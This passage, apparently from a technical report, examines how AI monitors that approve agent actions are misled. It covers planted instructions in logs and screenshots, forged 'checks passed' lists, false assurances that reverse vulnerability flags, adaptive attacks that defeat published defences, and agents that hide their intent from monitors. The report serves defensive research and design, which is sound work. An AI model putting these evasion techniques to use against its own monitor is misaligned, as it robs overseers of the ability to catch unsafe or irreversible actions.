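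Hufe and colleagues had anticipated one possible reason. Dyslexify stops words from reaching the class token, but many vision-language models pass every patch token to the language model, so the words can still get through. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads for every patch in these models. The rest may lie in how the language model uses the words it receives.

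### Why a screenshot monitor has to keep reading

Even if these methods worked perfectly in complete models, the booking company couldn't use them, because the words "2 failed" are the evidence. A monitor that can't read would see a page with some red on it and have to guess what the red meant. Blurring all detected text has the same problem, although it is a good defence for a camera system that only has to recognise objects.

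The company needs a monitor that reads the test results and ignores a misleading label on the same page. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built RIO-Bench, a benchmark for this combination. For each photograph, they ask one question about an object and one about the writing in the scene, both with and without a misleading word added. A model that ignores all text fails the reading questions, and a model that trusts all text fails the object questions.

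They then trained six open models in two ways. In one, the models saw only examples where they should ignore the added word. In the other, half the examples required them to read. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Objects, false label: before | After ignore training | After mixed training | Reading, clean image: before | After ignore training | After mixed training |
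|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 54.5 | 15.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 72.3 | 35.4 | 68.9 |

The first kind of training made the models worse at reading, and LLaVA lost almost three quarters of its reading accuracy. Only the reading questions reveal this damage, because both kinds of training look like a complete success on the object questions. A company that buys a monitor advertised as resistant to typographic attacks should therefore ask how well it reads.

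Mixed training kept most of the model's ability to read and improved reading when a misleading word was nearby. Waseda and colleagues also tried training one part of the model at a time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on objects with false labels fell from 65.9% to 62.3% when they trained only the vision encoder, but rose to 98.5% when they trained only the language model. This fits the small gains Liu and colleagues got from changing encoders, and suggests that a builder who can fine-tune should start with the language model.

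The near-perfect scores call for some caution because the false label was always one of the wrong answers on the list. All the trained Qwen and LLaVA models scored about the same with the false label as without it, or slightly better. They may have learned that an option written across the picture is never correct, which holds in this test but not elsewhere. The success banner is true on most of the booking company's pages, so a monitor that learned to treat banners as false would raise false alarms on sound updates. The training set should therefore include true labels as well.

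Prompts are a weaker alternative. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, a 2024 study, reduced the effect of false labels by asking models to describe the image in more detail or to ignore the writing. Waseda and colleagues tested a prompt, based on that study, that makes the model reason about the visual content first. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on falsely labelled objects from 65.9% to 76.1%, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 72.4% to 64.0%. Five of the six models also became worse at reading, and answers took twice as long.

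*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) makes the choice in the encoder, which is instructed to represent either the object or the writing. That would suit a task where it is clear beforehand which of the two is needed. The booking monitor, however, needs some of the words on a page and not others. RIO-Bench doesn't quite test that either, because its added words never look like part of the record. A false banner in the same font as the real results is a harder case.

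### How a log line becomes a command

False labels mislead a monitor that is still doing its assigned task. Instructions in the evidence work because the monitor also receives its task as text. The company writes that the monitor should check the test results and answer "flag" or "pass", and the monitor complies because its developers trained it to follow requests in ordinary language.

When something goes wrong, programs copy whatever they were processing into their logs, such as a search term, the name of an uploaded file or the contents of a form field. A sentence that a customer typed into the booking service's special requests box can therefore end up in its error log. The monitor receives that log in the same sequence of text as the company's instructions, so if the customer's sentence is worded as a request, the monitor may carry it out.

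A sign in front of a camera can have the same effect, because the encoder has learned to recognize text and the visual tokens it adds to the same sequence encode the sign's words. Checking the footage for tampering won't catch this, because the camera has recorded the scene accurately.

Restricting a monitor's answers to "flag" or "pass" limits the damage a planted instruction can do. An agent that obeys one might delete files or send data to a stranger, while the monitor can at worst give the wrong verdict. But that verdict may be the only safeguard against an agent taking those same actions.

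### Legibility and obedience

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) studied how the legibility of an instruction in an image affects a model's response. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests from a public test collection, both as typed text and as images of text in twelve letter sizes. Each image came with a neutral request to follow the instructions in it. GPT-4o judged whether each model had complied. The table gives the compliance rate for typed requests and the highest rate at any letter size.

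| Model | Typed | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |

Two of the models were much less likely to follow instructions in a picture than in typed text, and the other two showed little or no difference. So a company can't assume its monitor is safer with screenshots than with logs, or the reverse, without testing both.

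To measure legibility, the researchers used separate models that turn images and text into vectors in a shared space, as CLIP does. For a request *p* and its picture *I*, they calculated the distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1:

$$d(p, I) = \left\lVert \frac{v_I}{\lVert v_I \rVert} - \frac{t_p}{\lVert t_p \rVert} \right\rVert$$

A small distance means the picture resembles the typed request, at least for this encoder. Across the twelve sizes, the models complied more often when the average distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the model and the encoder.

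The relation is less smooth than these correlations suggest. Compliance was lowest when the letters were barely readable, rose quickly once the models could read them, and then stayed about level even as the distance kept shrinking. Legibility seems to act mostly as a threshold. Above it, compliance differed far more between the four models than between sizes.

Making screenshots less legible is therefore a poor defence. Heavy blurring reduced compliance by roughly 40% to 96%, but anything that hides a planted sentence from the monitor also hides a red label in letters of the same size. The only way to avoid this is to blur selectively, which requires knowing which words to trust.

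The compliance rates are weak evidence about monitors. Balakrishnan and colleagues asked the models to follow the picture and switched off the commercial services' safety filters, whereas a monitor's operator asks it to judge the picture. *Render Before Reading* found that models usually followed the typed instruction when it conflicted with a pictured one. This favours the operator, whose instructions are typed, but it doesn't help when the monitor reads a log, because the planted sentence is typed too.

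### Marking text as untrusted

Many systems wrap outside text in markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. The booking company should do this for logs, since it takes very little work. But attackers can imitate the markers, and models don't always treat the marked text as data. Origin labels like those of Zhang, Huang and Gu are stronger, but only builders who can modify and retrain a model can use them.

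Words in a screenshot are harder to mark as untrusted because they are part of the image. The company would first have to detect and transcribe them, then give the monitor the transcript in a marked block. But the original words would still be in the image, so the monitor would receive them twice, once with a warning and once without. Marking makes sense for screenshots only if the company also covers the untrusted words in the image.

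Like origin labels, markers also leave the monitor to decide whether a banner is true.

### Masking words and comparing verdicts

A different approach is to change the words and see whether the verdict changes. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) does this as a defence that needs no access to a model's internals, so a company can use it with commercial models. It finds the text in an image most likely to affect the answer, replaces it with two different texts unrelated to the image or the question, and bases its final answer on whether the answers to the edited images agree. On three benchmarks and four models, it had a recovery rate of 68–75% and a harm rate of about 1%.

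The low harm rate depends on questions that don't require reading. If the booking company replaced the most influential words on its test page, it would often replace the text that reports the failures, so it has to choose what to replace by where the text came from. It can replace the customer's sentence in the error list, because the verdict should never depend on it. It has to keep the test tool's status labels, so it can't use this method to tell a true label from a false one if both come from the tool.

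Suppose the company runs its monitor on the original screenshot and again with the customer's text covered, and flags the update if either run does. If each run has the 10% false-alarm rate from the measurement section, the combined rate will be between 10% and 20%, depending on how often the two runs raise false alarms on the same pages. For 9,900 harmless actions, that means between 990 and 1,980 false alarms. To limit them, the company could use only the covered version for the verdict and keep the original for human reviewers. Running the monitor on the original would then be useful mainly as a warning, since a verdict that changes from "flag" to "pass" when the customer's text is visible suggests that somebody has planted text to mislead the monitor.

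### Scanning for instructions

A scanner searches the evidence for sentences that look like commands and removes or reports them. Scanners that read only typed text will miss instructions in pictures, so the company has to transcribe its screenshots first. It should make the transcript from the same version of the image that the monitor receives, or the scanner and the monitor may read different words.

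Ordinary pages are full of commands. A web application asks users to retry, log in or contact support, and test reports recommend fixes. If a scanner wrongly reports 1% of harmless lines and a page has 40 of them, the chance of at least one false report is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} = 0.33$$

provided that the errors are independent. A third of all harmless pages would then need a second look, so the company would either have to lower the scanner's sensitivity or apply it only to text from outsiders.

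Test scores can also overstate how well such detectors work. Hufe and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish images with added words from the originals, and it separated them perfectly. But it had learned the look of the typed labels in that dataset and overlooked real writing in many of the original photographs. A single attention head scored lower, ranking an image with added words above an original in 88.7% of random pairs, but it also reacted to watermarks and copyright notices. A scanner that has learned one style of planted instruction could similarly miss others, and a test set in that style wouldn't reveal the problem.

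### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train a model on examples where the material contains an instruction and the right response is to carry on with the original task. This suits monitors better than training them to ignore text, because the model still reads the planted sentence and can report it as suspicious. The RIO-Bench results are encouraging by analogy, since balanced examples taught models to read selectively, but the misleading words in that benchmark were all false labels, not instructions.

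Training a monitor to resist planted instructions has to include pictures of text. *Seeing Through Conflicts* found that what models learn about ranking typed sources carries over only partly to such pictures. A monitor that resists every planted instruction in a log may therefore still follow one in a screenshot. The company should test the monitor with instructions in both forms and include harmless pages with ordinary requests to users, so that it doesn't learn to flag every instruction.

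### Attackers who can try again

Almost all of the figures above come from fixed sets of attacks that nobody adapted to the defence. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that researchers normally test defences against adaptive attackers, but argue that this wasn't feasible for Dyslexify because written words can't be optimised with gradients. That reason applies only to attackers who rely on gradients. An attacker who can see whether an attempt worked can change the text and try again without them.

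In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The defences included methods of marking untrusted text, scanners, and models trained to ignore planted instructions. The attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. The tests used typed text, so the results apply most directly to logs.

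These results don't make the defences worthless to the booking company. A customer who types something odd into a form once is a much weaker opponent than a research team with unlimited attempts, and an agent that repeats a planted sentence in good faith isn't adapting at all. What matters is how many attempts an attacker gets. If each one has a probability *p* of fooling the monitor, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

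$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 2%, this is 6% for three attempts, 33% for twenty and 64% for fifty. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. Anthropic's rule of calling in a human after three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, therefore also works as a defence against prompt injection, as long as the agent can't reset the count by starting a new session. The company should also consider how much detail its monitor includes in each refusal. A detailed reason helps an honest agent fix the two failed tests, but it also shows an attacker what to change next.

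## Logs, tool reports and code comments

Unlike a summary of a screenshot, a claim about a log or code change looks just like the evidence, because both are text. A line that reads "check passed" may come from the check itself, from a script that prints it regardless of the result, or from an old run. The monitor can tell these apart only by comparing the line with the rest of the text.

The best measurements come from code review, where a model decides whether code contains a security vulnerability. The code is the evidence, and comments, commit messages and reports from other tools are the accompanying text. The public dataset PrimeVul pairs real vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, so researchers have violations and harmless cases that often differ in only a few lines.

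### True notes, false assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao wrote a program that analyses C and C++ functions and produces short notes about risky operations, such as reading from a position in an array. Each note lists the checks that protect the operation and any check that seems to be missing. The study, published in October 2026, covers 916 pairs from PrimeVul, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

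The researchers kept each function fixed and changed only the notes. They gave the models true notes, false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing, and false alarms that a repaired function lacked the check its fix had added. A model could refute either kind of false note by reading the function. But the prompt described the analysis as exact for the code shown, which gave the models a reason to trust it.

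Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points in the two configurations that received them, which could be due to chance. The next table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations in the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, true notes | With false assurances | Repaired functions passed, true notes | With false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
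| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

Liu and Gao then ran seven more models. False assurances lowered detection by 19 points in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 in Qwen3.7-Flash and 13 in Qwen3.7-Max. The other three models showed no significant loss. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations and raised it in two.

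The largest drop was 19 points, and most of these results are based on about 80 vulnerable functions. Qwen-plus lost only one point on the first set of functions but 11 on a later one. Across Liu and Gao's pooled sets, deepseek-chat and qwen-plus each lost eight points.

The comparison with true notes also somewhat overstates the effect of the false assurances. True notes on a vulnerable function warn about the actual flaw, so swapping them for a false assurance removes a useful warning as well as adding a false claim. Relevant true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection by about six points over no notes, so losing the warning may account for roughly half of its 11-point drop.

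### Why reassurance gets past the monitor

A model that flags nearly everything can't show much response to a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, again relative to true notes:

$$\Delta_{\text{assurance}} = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{alarm}} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{true notes})$$

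The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second. Before running the seven additional models, Liu and Gao predicted that it would be positive. On average, false assurances made those models 11 points more likely to pass a vulnerable function, while false alarms made them six points less likely to flag a repaired one. The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

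The written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%. The models typically responded to an alarm by going to the operation, finding the check and dismissing the note, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact without looking further. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could find most of the errors but often didn't look for them unless asked.

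Some of the gap probably also exists because false assurances are harder to refute. A model can refute an alarm by finding one line, but to refute an assurance it may have to rule out a check anywhere before the operation. Exceptions to the pattern include Qwen-plus, which disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and Kimi K2.6, which flagged most functions and barely responded to either.

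An agent with something to hide will reassure the monitor about its work rather than raise false alarms, and most of these models check reassuring claims least. An honest but mistaken agent also offers reassurance, because it believes that the work is finished. A test that averages results over false reassurances and false alarms would therefore underestimate the danger.

Deepseek-chat's figures give a rough estimate of how much false notes weaken detection. With true notes, it flagged 75% of vulnerable functions and 33% of repaired ones, for a d′ of 1.11. If false assurances accompany only the vulnerable functions, the hit rate falls to 64% and d′ to 0.80, and lowering the flagging threshold can't reverse the drop in d′.

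Scepticism towards alarms can also lead a monitor to reject true ones. When deepseek-chat checked true concerns about vulnerable and repaired functions, it rejected 45% of them. A monitor with the same tendency might dismiss a genuine error message.

### Cues about the author, the task and earlier verdicts

Liu and Gao's notes made specific claims that a model could check against the code, but much of the text around a code change is vaguer. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (June 2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues measured how such text affects eight models. They used 435 PrimeVul pairs, plus vulnerable Java and Python code, and tested a reassuring and an alarming version of each cue. The last column of the table below shows their C and C++ results, averaged over the eight models.

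| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Extra vulnerabilities flagged with the alarming version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's security background | Principal security engineer | Newly hired junior developer | 11 points |
| Author's record on efficiency | Long-time contributor | First-time contributor with a rejected contribution | 15 points |
| Consequences of an error | Benefit of recognising safe code | Harm from missing a vulnerability | 25 points |
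| Task | Verify that code follows guidelines | Look for violations of guidelines | 20 points |
| Earlier verdict | An analysis found the code safe | An analysis found it vulnerable | 15 points |
| Earlier checks | The code passed | The code did not pass | 12 points |

Prompts that stressed the benefit of recognising safe code lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while prompts that stressed the harm from a missed vulnerability changed it by less than one point. So a well-meant instruction to avoid delaying code could cause a monitor to miss more vulnerabilities. The author cues mostly affected the open models.

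The cue about earlier checks most resembles a success line in a log. Compared with the neutral prompt, a report that the code had passed lowered detection by 2 to 23 points in six models and raised it by 3 to 4 points in DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5.2.

In nearly every comparison, the false-alarm rate moved along with the hit rate. A regression across all models and cues gave a slope of 0.994, so when a cue raised the hit rate by ten points, it typically raised the false-alarm rate by ten as well. The published rates for the explicit earlier verdicts make it possible to calculate d′ and *c*:

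| Model | Earlier verdict | *H* | *F* | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 73% | 63% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safe | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vulnerable | 89% | 84% | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| Llama 3.3 | None | 52% | 49% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 | Safe | 28% | 23% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | Vulnerable | 69% | 68% | 0.05 | −0.48 |
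| GPT-5.2 | None | 90% | 86% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | Safe | 90% | 89% | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | Vulnerable | 81% | 78% | 0.12 | −0.82 |

The cues mainly changed the models' criterion for flagging code, as Shahriar and colleagues conclude. GPT-5.2 even flagged less code when it saw the alarming verdict. But d′ was close to zero from the start, so the models could hardly tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones and had little discriminability to lose. The experiment therefore can't show that such cues leave a more capable monitor's discriminability intact. The prompt also forbade the models to reason before answering and limited their explanations to ten words.

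The steady d′ also depends on giving the same cue to vulnerable and repaired functions. If only the vulnerable functions were labeled with the false "safe" verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag 61% of them and 63% of the repaired ones.

Shahriar and colleagues also simulated a code-review tool. They took code changes that the models had previously flagged as vulnerable and added forged information about each one. A forged list of passed checks alone turned between 6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 67% (Llama 3.3) of the flags into passes. Adding a respected author's name and a reminder about delays to the list reversed 97% of flags for Llama 3.3, but only 16% for Claude. These rates include ordinary variation between runs, and the test had no version with harmless information of the same kind, so the false content may not account for the whole effect.

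### Comments that had almost no effect

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found no such effect. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and compared versions without comments to versions with adversarial comments. These claimed, for example, that a security team had already approved the code or that another system blocked the attack.

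| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 94% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 92% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 92% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89% | 93% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96% | 92% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 71% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70% | 72% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53% | 58% | 12 | 17 |

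None of the differences is statistically significant. With the comments added, the eight models together had 48 new misses and 53 new detections, which is what ordinary variation between runs would produce. On 30 of the programs, Thornton also tried more elaborate comments, such as detailed records of fictional reviews, but they worked no better.

### What could explain the difference

The choice of models can't be the main reason the results differ, because GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 appear in both studies. A false "safe" verdict lowered Llama 3.3's detection by 24 points in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, while Thornton's comments lowered it by one point.

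Sample size is only a partial explanation. For Llama 3.3, the standard error formula from the measurement section gives a 95% interval from an eight-point gain to a ten-point loss. Thornton's test could therefore have missed a moderate effect in that model, but not one of 24 points. For the five commercial models together, the interval is only about two points either side of zero if their answers are independent. The models reviewed the same programs, so the true interval may be somewhat wider.

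The difficulty of the evidence seems more important, because a false claim has to outweigh much stronger evidence when a flaw is plain to see. The commercial models detected about nine in ten of Thornton's vulnerabilities without help. PrimeVul's functions come from real projects, and the models could barely tell them from their repaired versions. Shahriar and colleagues also found that earlier verdicts moved detection by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that require tracing what a program does, and by 10 points for those with a recognisable pattern. The one program in Thornton's set that several models missed with an adversarial comment fits this, since its flaw lies in the combined effect of several authorisation steps.

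The supposed source of the claim probably matters too. In the main experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the earlier verdict was part of the typed request, while Liu and Gao presented their notes as the output of an exact analysis. A code comment has neither kind of authority. The source also mattered in Li, Wang and colleagues' work with images, where the decision models changed more of their correct answers when a wrong conclusion was attributed to a tool.

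Thornton's scoring could also have hidden some misses. It counted a vulnerability as detected if the model's response contained a relevant keyword, so a response that repeated and agreed with an adversarial comment containing that keyword could pass as a detection. Thornton argues that using the same keywords for both versions cancels any bias, but this bias can arise only in the version with the comment. Thornton manually checked 14 responses to the more elaborate comments and found one such case, with a confidence interval that reaches 21%. The test set also contained no harmless code, so it provides no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate d′ or *c*.

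Finally, Thornton's comments were fixed in advance. Liu and Gao cite a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which attackers repeatedly refined the descriptions of code changes and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past production review systems. Blunt, reusable descriptions could backfire by raising suspicion.

Thornton's result is therefore good evidence that a false comment has little effect when a capable model can easily see the flaw, but much weaker evidence about subtle flaws, authoritative-looking tool reports or an adaptive attacker. This is another reason for the booking company to test easy violations separately.

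### A log with a false summary line

Suppose the booking company asks its agent to move all bookings to a new database. The agent copies them, submits the log below and asks to delete the old database.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 02:14:03 | Copy started: 48,210 bookings in 5 batches |
| 02:14:41 | Batch 1 written: 10,000 bookings |
| 02:15:20 | Batch 2 written: 10,000 bookings |
| 02:15:58 | Batch 3 written: 10,000 bookings |
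| 02:16:31 | Batch 4 timed out and skipped |
| 02:17:02 | Batch 5 written: 8,210 bookings |
| 02:17:03 | Check succeeded: all bookings copied |

The batches the program wrote add up to 38,210, so 10,000 bookings are missing from the new database. The last line is false, perhaps because the script compares the two totals but prints the same message whatever the result. If the monitor approves the deletion, the company could lose those bookings for good.

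Even if the company deleted the last line, which is only an assurance, the monitor could still work out from the other entries that the copy was incomplete. If the company deleted the batch entries instead, the monitor would have nothing to check the assurance against. It should not approve an irreversible action based on the assurance alone.

A false alarm in the same place would do less harm than a false success message if the monitor behaved like Liu and Gao's models. If all five batches had succeeded but the last line reported missing bookings, the monitor would probably look for the missing batch, find all five and dismiss the message. A success message would give it no reason to check the earlier lines.

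A monitor may miss a false claim even when the entries that contradict it are nearby. In one of Liu and Gao's experiments, the prompt showed a false assurance right next to the line of code it cited. The line contradicted the assurance, but including it did not improve deepseek-chat's detection. Having the monitor verify each claim in a separate call may work better for the company.

Findings from code review apply only partly to logs. A model can often tell whether a claim about a function is true by reading the code, because it shows the instructions the computer will follow. A log contains only what its programs recorded, so a missing entry for batch 4 could mean that the batch failed or that nobody logged it. Real logs can also run to thousands of lines, compared with at most 150 in Liu and Gao's main set, so checking a success message takes more work and the monitor may be more likely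 to skip the check. However, many failures are easier to catch than most PrimeVul vulnerabilities because the log includes words such as "timed out". The company should therefore test its monitor both on logs that state the failure and on logs where only the totals reveal it.

It should also change the summary line separately from the entries. Suppose it builds 100 logs of incomplete copies and 100 of complete ones, and gets these invented results:

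| Summary line | Incomplete copies passed | Complete copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| True | 5 | 4 |
| False | 32 | 7 |

A false success message causes 12 more misses than no summary line, while a false failure message causes three fewer false alarms than no line, so the asymmetry is 0.12 − (−0.03) = 0.15. The false success message causes 27 more misses than a true line, which is the company's loss when a script that should report a failure reports success. Of those 27 misses, 15 come from losing the accurate report of the failure and 12 from the false line misleading the monitor.

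The raw entries may be false too if the agent controls the program that writes them. A tamper-evident log can reveal that someone changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was false when the program wrote it.

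## Choosing what the monitor may read

A false summary can't mislead a monitor that never receives it, so the first design decision is which text to withhold. However, the monitor also needs some of the text around an action, such as the user's request or the log entries that show 10,000 bookings are missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both use monitors to approve their programming agents' actions, but they give these monitors different text to read.

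### Requests and commands only

Anthropic's auto mode shows its monitor the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the exact commands the agent wants to run. It removes what the agent writes to the user, the descriptions the agent attaches to its commands, and all tool output.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision, for example by claiming to own the files it wants to delete. It removes tool output because planted instructions usually arrive that way. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The monitor never sees the file, but it can still block the command because it sees that the passwords are being sent there and that the user didn't ask for this.

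Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool output to the monitor's input, and the monitor did worse on a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. In another test, the monitor saw only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

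This comparison supports Anthropic's choice only weakly. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and its set contains 52 actions, so each action accounts for about two percentage points. It also reports the combined effect of messages and tool output, so either could have caused the harm.

According to Anthropic, the current version also shows the monitor CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions, but leaves out commands that only read or search files. When a second agent finishes a delegated task, the monitor judges that agent's final report as well as its actions, because planted text could pass through the report to the first agent.

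Some of the agent's words still reach the monitor. A comment inside a script is part of the command that creates the script, so the monitor reads it. The agent's words might also reach the monitor through CLAUDE.md. Anthropic doesn't let the monitor take its rule settings from the project folder, because a copied project could then contain its own exceptions. For the same reason, a company that lets its monitor read an instruction file should control who can edit that file.

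### More text or better evidence

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more informative comparison of inputs. It uses 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read either the command alone or the full dialogue, including tool output. In some versions, it also received a short report of what the command had done in a trial run.

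| What the monitor read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Command, full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, giving the monitor the dialogue prevented much of the harm, but the monitor also blocked more of the harmless twins. Giving it the report reduced both kinds of error. When the monitor already had the report, adding the dialogue seems to have increased the harm, which occurred in eight tasks instead of one. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so this difference is suggestive at best.

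These tasks also understate how useful the user's request is. Destroying a protected file was always wrong in these tasks, so the monitor could decide from the effects alone. In ordinary work, a user may want the same file deleted, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases without the request. The booking company should therefore keep showing the monitor the request, and look for better evidence before showing it more of the conversation.

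### Messages and tool output as context

OpenAI gives the monitor for its programming agent, Codex, a fuller view. According to *Auto-review*, the monitor reads a compact transcript with the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The monitor is itself an agent and can run read-only checks when information is missing, though it rarely does. It reviews only actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex normally works.

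The main argument for this view is that a command can be hard to judge without its history. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Some user messages make sense only alongside the agent's words. If the agent asks whether it should delete the old database and the user replies "yes, go ahead", a monitor that can't see the question can't determine what the user approved.

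For example, a fault in the Codex software caused it to replace the whole transcript with a one-line placeholder when the user's messages alone took up too much space. Lin explains in *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* that the monitor could then lose the recent tool call and result that showed what it was reviewing, especially for network requests. An earlier version of the code described such a request only by its target, host, protocol and port, which don't show why the agent wants to make the connection.

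Showing the monitor more also gives an attacker more text to work with. OpenAI's *prompt changes to guardian* tells the monitor to treat the transcript, the tool results and the planned action as untrusted evidence and to ignore instructions inside them. Such warnings recovered only a few percentage points in the experiments with false captions. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the monitor into approving commands.

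No published test seems to compare the two designs with the same agent and monitor model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an outside comparison of the two products, but the products ran different agents and monitors, so the results can't show how much the choice of input mattered.

### What the monitor loses

Without tool output, the monitor can't tell where a value came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the command looks the same either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation because it considers protection from planted instructions more important.

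Missing output can cause both false alarms and misses. Auto mode blocks a forced deletion if the command refers to the folder through a variable whose value the monitor can't see. The agent can clear the block by writing the full path in the command. A miss is more likely when the monitor fills the gap with a harmless assumption. In sessions where Claude Code itself sends the review requests, the monitor can see that the agent checked whether a code repository is public, but not the result. Anthropic says the monitor treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the monitor can read evidence that it is public, such as a message from the user.

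Anthropic fills some of these gaps with facts that its own software collects. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether the project has any and shows the monitor the result. On one set of artificial attacks, the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which Anthropic attributes mainly to this kind of context, along with new rules for handling data. The monitor gets a fact from the tool without the rest of the tool's output, and the agent cannot influence how that fact is worded.

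For the booking company, withholding all tool output from the monitor would remove the evidence. Even if the user had explicitly approved the deletion in the database example, only the log would show that it would destroy 10,000 bookings. Auto mode mostly checks whether the user authorised an action, which it can largely determine from requests and commands, but a monitor that has to decide whether a claim is true needs the tool output.

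### A separate monitor for reasoning

Both companies keep the agent's hidden reasoning away from the monitor that approves actions. That monitor may therefore miss a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-looking command, even when the reasoning reveals it. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch such cases, so Anthropic regards monitoring of reasoning as a complement to monitoring of actions. The action monitor can still block a dangerous command when the agent conceals its purpose in its reasoning.

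Trębacz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Auto-review's limits. An agent that hides its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. They don't regard Auto-review as protection against such an agent and call for using it alongside other methods, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

The booking company should use one monitor for the screenshot and another for the reasoning, because reasoning can also persuade a monitor, as the reasoning traces in JUPE did. A single monitor that reads both may catch a few bad intentions but accept more mistakes made in good faith.

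The reasoning monitor should be able to add a flag but not remove one. That way it can't cause new misses, although it will cause some false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless actions in the invented example from the measurement section, it adds at most 99 false alarms to the existing 990. It won't help much when an agent is honestly mistaken, because the agent's reasoning shows no sign of a bad purpose.

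### Keeping the screenshot without the story

A screenshot is also tool output, because the agent gets it by calling a browser tool. If the booking company copied auto mode's rule, the rule would hide the two red rows from its monitor along with any planted text.

OpenAI's design doesn't solve this either. The Codex code from March 2026 converts each tool result to text before adding it to the monitor's transcript, so a picture would probably not have reached the monitor. OpenAI still asks the user, not the monitor, to approve access to apps that the agent operates through Computer Use.

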